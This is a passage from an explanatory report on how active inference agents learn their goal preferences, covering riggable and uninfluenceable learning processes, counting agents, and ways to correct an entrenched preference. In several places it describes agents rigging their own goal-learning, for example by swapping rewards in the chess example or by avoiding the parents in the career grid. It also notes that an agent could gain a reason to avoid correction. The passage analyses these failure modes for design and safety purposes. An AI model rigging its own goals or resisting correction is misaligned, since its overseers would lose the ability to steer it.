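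| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer with equal probability, independently | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | Decides the answer | Riggable |

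To define these terms, let *h* be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and let P(R | *h*) be the probability that the learning process then gives to the goal R. The process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | *h*) = the sum over all possible environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the environment determines which goal is right, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the average goal the agent can expect to learn is the same whatever it does next. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

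An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by swapping, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

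An agent with a riggable learning process may avoid finding out what its goal should be. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career choice on a small grid where both parents always answered "doctor". Until the agent asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers. It learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 points under that mixed goal. That choice scored −0.1 under the goal it would have learned from either parent, whereas going straight for the doctor's stethoscope scored 0.9.

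### Applying the definitions to a counting agent

This application of the definitions and any calculations below without a cited source are this report's own. For the agent with a kitchen, a hall and one starting count for each, the preference for a room can be treated as the probability that the room is its goal. After ten visits to the kitchen, the probability that the kitchen is the goal is 11/12. After ten visits to the hall instead, it is 1/12. The house is the same in both cases and only the agent's actions differ, so the process is riggable.

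The process is riggable even at γ = 1, because an agent that always went to the kitchen would end up with a different preference from one that always went to the hall. The kitchen's share of the counts has no tendency to rise or fall when averaged over the agent's own random choices, but the definition of riggability compares different ways of acting. By contrast, an agent's estimate of how often it overshoots on ice is uninfluenceable, since it depends on a fact about the ice.

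An agent can have a riggable process without trying to rig it. Pepper ignores its own updates when it plans, so it changes its goal without planning to. A designer could create an incentive to rig the process by letting a counting agent predict its own updates. Suppose the agent makes ten visits, earns a point for each visit to its goal room, and judges the total by the preference it will have at the end. Ten visits to one room are worth 10 × 11/12, or about 9.2 points, while five visits to each room are worth 5, so the agent would do best to commit to one room immediately. If it judged the future by its present preference instead, it would have a reason to avoid anything likely to change that preference, including a correction.

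Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The equivalent for a counting agent is to count the visits that a fixed default policy would have made, rather than its own.

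Someone then has to choose the default policy, and that choice largely determines the goal. A policy of wandering at random around the lake would give the agent no reason to prefer the Frisbee to the hole. With an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions can't change the goal, but the goal may still be a bad one.

Preventing rigging also makes the goal harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to settle a great deal in advance. With a counting agent, the designer has some ways to intervene later, but they can be slow.

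### Correcting a settled preference

Suppose a hole-seeker has 200 counts for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee, and adds one count per trip. A supervisor starts taking it to the Frisbee. The agent has nothing left to learn about the lake, so only the counts affect its choices.

| Supervised trips | Preference for the Frisbee | Chance of choosing it at γ = 1 | Chance of choosing it at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
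| 0 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 20% | 6% |
| 199 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 871 | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| 3,799 | 0.95 | 95% | 99.7% |

The two counts are equal after 199 trips, and the Frisbee's is higher after 200. If the agent always picks the best plan, the first 198 trips have no effect on where it goes when left alone. The supervisor would see no progress and might reasonably give up.

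The agent's behaviour after the supervisor leaves depends on the choice precision, γ. At γ = 1, its long-run behaviour stays close to what it was when the supervisor left, so after 199 supervised trips it divides its time about equally between the Frisbee and the hole. At γ = 2, the agent will eventually lock into one or the other, and the chance that it locks into the Frisbee rises from about 4 per cent after 179 supervised trips to 50 per cent after 199 and 95 per cent after 219. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to continue for 871 trips, because the same loop that entrenched the hole will entrench the Frisbee.

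Correcting the agent takes far less supervision at the start. If the agent begins with one count for each outcome, two supervised trips to the Frisbee give it a 98 per cent chance of locking into the Frisbee at γ = 2. If supervision starts only when the hole has 200 counts, correction takes about a hundred times as many trips.

Each trip in the wrong direction generally takes one supervised trip to cancel, so the number of supervised trips needed grows in proportion to how long the agent has been running. A Pepper agent that had spent all 2,500 steps of the main experiment in one category would need 2,500 supervised steps in another to make the two counts equal. If the agent gets stuck in the wrong outcome, each visit takes more supervised trips to cancel. The jammed cellar added five counts per visit, so cancelling each visit would take five ordinary visits elsewhere.

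Part-time supervision is less effective still, because the agent keeps adding to the wrong count whenever the supervisor is away. If the hole-seeker always picks the best plan and the supervisor controls 60 per cent of its trips, the counts become equal only after 995 trips, 597 of them supervised. If the supervisor controls half the trips or fewer, the Frisbee count never catches up.

A designer can shorten the process by giving supervised trips more weight. If each counts as 20 trips, ten are enough to put the Frisbee ahead. But the supervisor's mistakes then also count 20 times as much, as does interference by anyone who can impersonate the supervisor. The designer can also have the agent count only its last 100 trips. It then never needs more than 51 supervised ones, however long it has been running, but it will forget the correction just as quickly if it later drifts back to the hole.

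### Resetting and editing the counts

A designer can also change the preference directly, without retraining the agent through experience, because the preference is a short list of numbers. Resetting the counts to 1 and 1 immediately erases the preference for the hole. But the agent then has the same preferences it started with, and at γ = 2 it has an even chance of locking into the hole again. The chance is higher if something about the environment, such as the agent's starting position, pushed it towards the hole the first time. A reset is therefore much more useful if the supervisor then makes the first few trips with the agent.

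Swapping the counts is even quicker. With a count of 200 for the Frisbee and 1 for the hole, the agent prefers the Frisbee as strongly as it used to prefer the hole, and its own visits will tend to maintain that preference.

To make this edit, the designer has to know which count belongs to which outcome. That is easy when the outcomes are "hole" and "Frisbee", but on the lake Pepper has 3,200 counts for unnamed hidden-state categories. The designer could show the agent the desired scene and record which categories the network assigns to it. But other scenes will share some of those categories, so raising the counts for those categories could make the agent prefer places the designer never considered.

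Neither method works reliably if the agent keeps learning in an environment that favours the wrong outcome. The designer can prevent a relapse by freezing the counts after the edit, which turns the agent into an ordinary one with a fixed preference.

### Learning a goal from an expert

A designer who can't write a goal down may still be able to demonstrate it. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), the agent learns its preference from recordings of an expert doing the task. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

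Shin and colleagues point out that several earlier studies made the final goal the preferred outcome at every time step. That can work when the preference doesn't depend on time, but in many tasks what the agent should seek next differs from what it should seek eventually, and a recording of an expert contains both.

They also show that expected free energy behaves like a long-run value with the sign reversed. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore minimise it, provided that the agent's reward at each step is

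*r* = log P(next observation | C) + (epistemic value of the step).

The expert's behaviour supplies the preference in the first term, and the second term still encourages exploration. Shin and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as traditional inverse reinforcement learning.

Pooling an expert's observations across time steps could still give an agent the wrong goal. On the lake, an expert who walks straight to the Frisbee observes three neutral squares, including the start, and then the Frisbee. If the recording stops there, three of the four observations are neutral, and the agent will prefer neutral squares by three to one. If the recording continues to the 15th time step with the expert still on the Frisbee's square, 12 of the 15 observations are of the Frisbee, and the agent will prefer it by four to one. Keeping a separate preference for each time step avoids the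 problem, because the agent then learns to prefer neutral squares for the first three steps and the Frisbee at the fourth.

The agent cannot alter recordings made before it starts, so they fix its goal in advance, provided it learns from them alone. If it also counts its own visits, the expert's recorded observations become a large set of starting counts, which enough experience can outweigh.

### Learning from successes

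A robot may need to keep learning its preferences while it practises, because a few recordings of an expert can't cover every situation. If the robot only copies the expert, small mistakes also tend to take it off the recorded path and into situations the recordings don't include. *R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents an active inference agent designed for this problem. The agent controls a simulated robot from camera images, in tasks that give little or no reward until the robot reaches the goal.

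Nguyen and colleagues train a neural network to predict which states a robot should prefer next, starting from a small set of demonstrations. As the robot practises, it sorts its experience into successes and failures and uses the contrast to improve the network. The learned preference guides the robot back towards paths that lead to success. The researchers also considered two simpler ways to specify the goal, but a picture of the finished task gives little guidance along the way, and writing out a preference over everything the camera might show is impractical.

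Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent earned more reward, succeeded more often and was more stable than the systems they compared it with. These included earlier active inference agents and DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement learning system that also learns a world model.

As in a counting agent, the preference changes with the agent's own experience, but failure can't become a goal merely by happening often. If the hole-seeker had counted only successful episodes, its 200 falls would have added nothing to its preference for the hole, and a single trip to the Frisbee would have put the Frisbee ahead.

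Learning preferences from experience works in the R-AIF set-up because a person has already defined success, using a fixed function of the environment's state that determines whether the robot has reached its goal. If that function marked the wrong states as successes, the robot would learn to prefer those states. If a person instead judged each attempt as the robot practised, the process would also become riggable, because the robot's behaviour could affect the person's judgement.

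A designer can influence a preference even without a success signal, by choosing which experience the agent learns from. Kim and colleagues did this when they reduced the share of their simulated infant's episodes that included a sticker from half to about 5 per cent. If a preference followed those shares exactly, the bare arm's lead over the sticker would rise from zero to ln 19, or 2.9 nats. Selecting data can therefore specify a goal as effectively as writing one down, but it is easier to do by accident, because a designer may not realise that choosing which recordings to keep affects the agent's goals.

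### Writing the goal by hand

For a simple task, the designer can write the preference directly. Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of doing so. The preferences were either hard (for a single square) or soft (favouring squares nearer the goal), each with or without intermediate goals. The team ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
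| Hard | Yes | Every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Some agents still failed occasionally after episode 17 |
| Hard | No | On the goal square 14.2% of the time |
| Soft | No | On the goal square 15% of the time |

Even a perfect agent could be on the goal square only 20 per cent of the time, because the goal is four moves from the start and each episode has five time steps. The last two figures are therefore better than they look, and the agents without intermediate goals succeeded in roughly three-quarters of their episodes. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then quickly recovered.

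Only six of the 256 possible four-move plans reach the goal. Agents with intermediate goals each settled on one of the six, while agents without them eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this broader experience could make the second group more robust if something blocked a route, although the experiment didn't include a blocked route. Intermediate goals make an agent more predictable in familiar conditions but may make it less able to cope when conditions change.

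An agent's behavior can be hard to predict even when its preference is fixed and known. The agents that overrated unfamiliar plans usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, and the successful plans had a high enough combined probability. If the agents had instead followed the single most probable plan, the same preferences could have produced more failures.

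Handwritten goals can also be incomplete. In one test on the frozen lake, Sajid and colleagues penalised the hole but gave the agents no reason to want the Frisbee. The active inference agent, the Bayesian reinforcement learner and the Q-learning agent all went in circles until they ran out of moves, without ever reaching the Frisbee. The first two had models in which the hole could be on either of two squares, one of which held the Frisbee, so they avoided both. Adding a reward of 100 for the Frisbee fixed the problem in all three. Because the goal was explicit, the designers could easily spot the omission and correct it without having to outweigh hundreds of earlier visits.

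### When nobody can write the goal down

The best argument for learned preferences is that designers sometimes can't write a goal down. Sajid and colleagues say this can happen when preferences change over time, when the designer can't tell outcomes apart, or when the designer doesn't understand the task well enough. They recommend Pepper for adaptive agents in real environments where no one can define a reward function beforehand.

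A designer who can't write a goal down usually still has one. Someone who can't define a tidy kitchen may still object strongly to an agent that learns to prefer a messy one because it has seen more of them. If the designer can demonstrate the goal or recognise success, the agent can learn from an expert or from successes, which uses knowledge that is ignored when the agent only counts how often it has experienced each outcome. Counting is more suitable when the designer has no preference among the possible outcomes and wants the agent to settle on one. For example, if a cleaning robot can recharge at any of five identical sockets, it doesn't matter that chance events in its first week determined which one it prefers.

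Some researchers, such as Kim and colleagues, fix the preferences that matter for survival and let the agent learn the rest. The designer then has to stop the learned preferences from outweighing the fixed ones. Suppose the robot counts only its last 50 visits and each socket also has a permanent count of 1. The robot's preference for its most familiar socket can then exceed its preference for an unused one by at most ln 51, or 3.9 nats, per step. Over a 15-step plan, the difference can reach 59 nats. If a collision takes up only one step of the plan, the fixed preference has to penalise it by more than 59 nats, or the robot might accept a collision to spend the other steps at its favourite socket.

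Learned preferences also make testing less informative. Identical agents can develop opposite preferences, so a successful test of one is weak evidence about another, and an agent that passes today may have a different preference after another month of counting. A designer can recover much of the lost predictability by letting one agent learn, freezing its counts, testing it thoroughly, and then copying its counts and world model into the others. The copies will all have the same fixed preferences, but they won't adapt them to the places where they work.
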